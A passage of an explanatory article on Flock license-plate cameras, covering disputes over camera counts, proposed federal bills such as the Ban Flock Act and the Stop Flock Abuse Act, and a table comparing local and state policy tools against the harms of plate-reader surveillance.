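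The number of Flock cameras is in dispute. In September 2026 cybersecurity researcher Joshua Michael published a map of more than 170,000, while the company has consistently said it has 120,000. Michael says he obtained the locations through an access token that Flock's website had exposed, and that Flock has since threatened to sue him. A portal can't disclose cameras that the local government doesn't know about, and Smalley reported that officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, discovered 14 Flock cameras they hadn't known about or issued permits for.

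### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that meaningfully limits the collection and sharing of location data the way the European Union's data protection regulation does, according to an opinion article in Live Science. In autumn 2026, members of Congress proposed several narrower rules for plate readers.

Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act on 2 October, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage* (Cox, 2026). The bill would bar federal agencies from using plate readers of any brand. It would also bar them from getting the data that others collect, according to *New bill would bar federal government use of Flock cameras* (Scripps News, 2026). People could sue the federal government if its use of the cameras violated their rights. Smalley writes that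 states using the cameras would also lose federal funding.

Despite its name, the bill would not order any city to take down its cameras. Its prohibitions apply to federal agencies and federal money, so a city could keep using cameras it pays for from its own budget. Texas, for example, bought thousands of cameras with a state fee on car insurance. The funding rule's effect on such places would depend on its scope. Losing federal grants for cameras would cost most cities little, but a state that risked losing all its federal funding would probably remove its cameras at once.

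The Ban Flock Act would address the fear of immigration enforcement most directly. Federal officers could no longer hold accounts or ask a city for access. They might still ask a friendly local officer to run a search, as seems to have happened in Washington state. The bill would not address wrongful stops by local police or a local officer who stalks his wife.

Republican senator Josh Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act, which he introduced two days earlier, has a milder name but would reach further into local police work. According to Smalley, it would:

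- require officers to get written approval before a search, and supervisors to audit searches routinely;
- limit retention to 10 days and require encryption;
- ban facial recognition on the cameras;
- forbid companies and local governments to sell or share the data with private third parties; and
- exempt drivers' data from public-records requests.

The last provision would prevent people from getting drivers' movements by asking a city for them. But residents of Pflugerville learned of nearly 1.6 million outside searches through a records request, and such discoveries would be much harder if the exemption also covered audit logs. Chad Marlow of the ACLU welcomed the interest from both parties but said only a ban would keep people fully safe.

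Another Republican bill would withhold federal money from municipalities that use federal funds for plate readers, red-light cameras or speed cameras, according to *Republican Anti-Flock Bill Might Ban All Automated Traffic Enforcement* (King, 2026). A city could avoid the penalty by paying for the cameras itself. None of these bills appears to have passed by early December, and in October it was unclear whether congressional leaders would schedule a vote before the new Congress.

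### Which tools address which harms

Unlike the other tools, surveillance ordinances and AB 481, California's law on police equipment, set a procedure and leave the limits to elected officials. The table compares how each tool would address the four harms behind most disputes over plate readers.

| Tool | Searches by outside agencies | Officers' personal searches | Wrongful stops | A record of everyone's movements | Who can undo it |
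|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | Ends them for the city's own cameras | Ends them for the city's own cameras | Ends alerts from the city's own cameras | Ends it, except for neighbours' and private cameras | Whoever can sign a new contract |
| Changing vendor | Depends on the new system's sharing settings | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | The city |
| Deletion within minutes | Prevents searches of the past, but not hot-list alerts | Prevents searches of the past, but not misuse of hot lists | No effect | Prevents it | The state legislature |
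| Seven-day deletion | Limits them to the past week | Limits them to the past week | No effect | Shortens it | Usually the police department |
| State limits on purpose and sharing | Forbids many, but officers can disguise their reasons | Forbids them, but relies on audits | Helps if police must verify alerts | Little effect | The state legislature |
| Criminal penalties | Little effect | Deters officers who expect to be caught | No effect | No effect | The legislature, or prosecutors who decline to bring charges |
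| Transparency portal | Can reveal them if it is complete | Rarely reveals them | No effect | No effect | The police department |
| Surveillance ordinance | Lets the council set limits and review them | Lets the council set limits and review them | Lets the council require checks | Lets the council refuse or end it | The council |
| Ban Flock Act, if passed | Ends direct federal access, but not searches by other local police | No effect on local officers | No effect on local police | Ends only federal agencies' own use | Congress |
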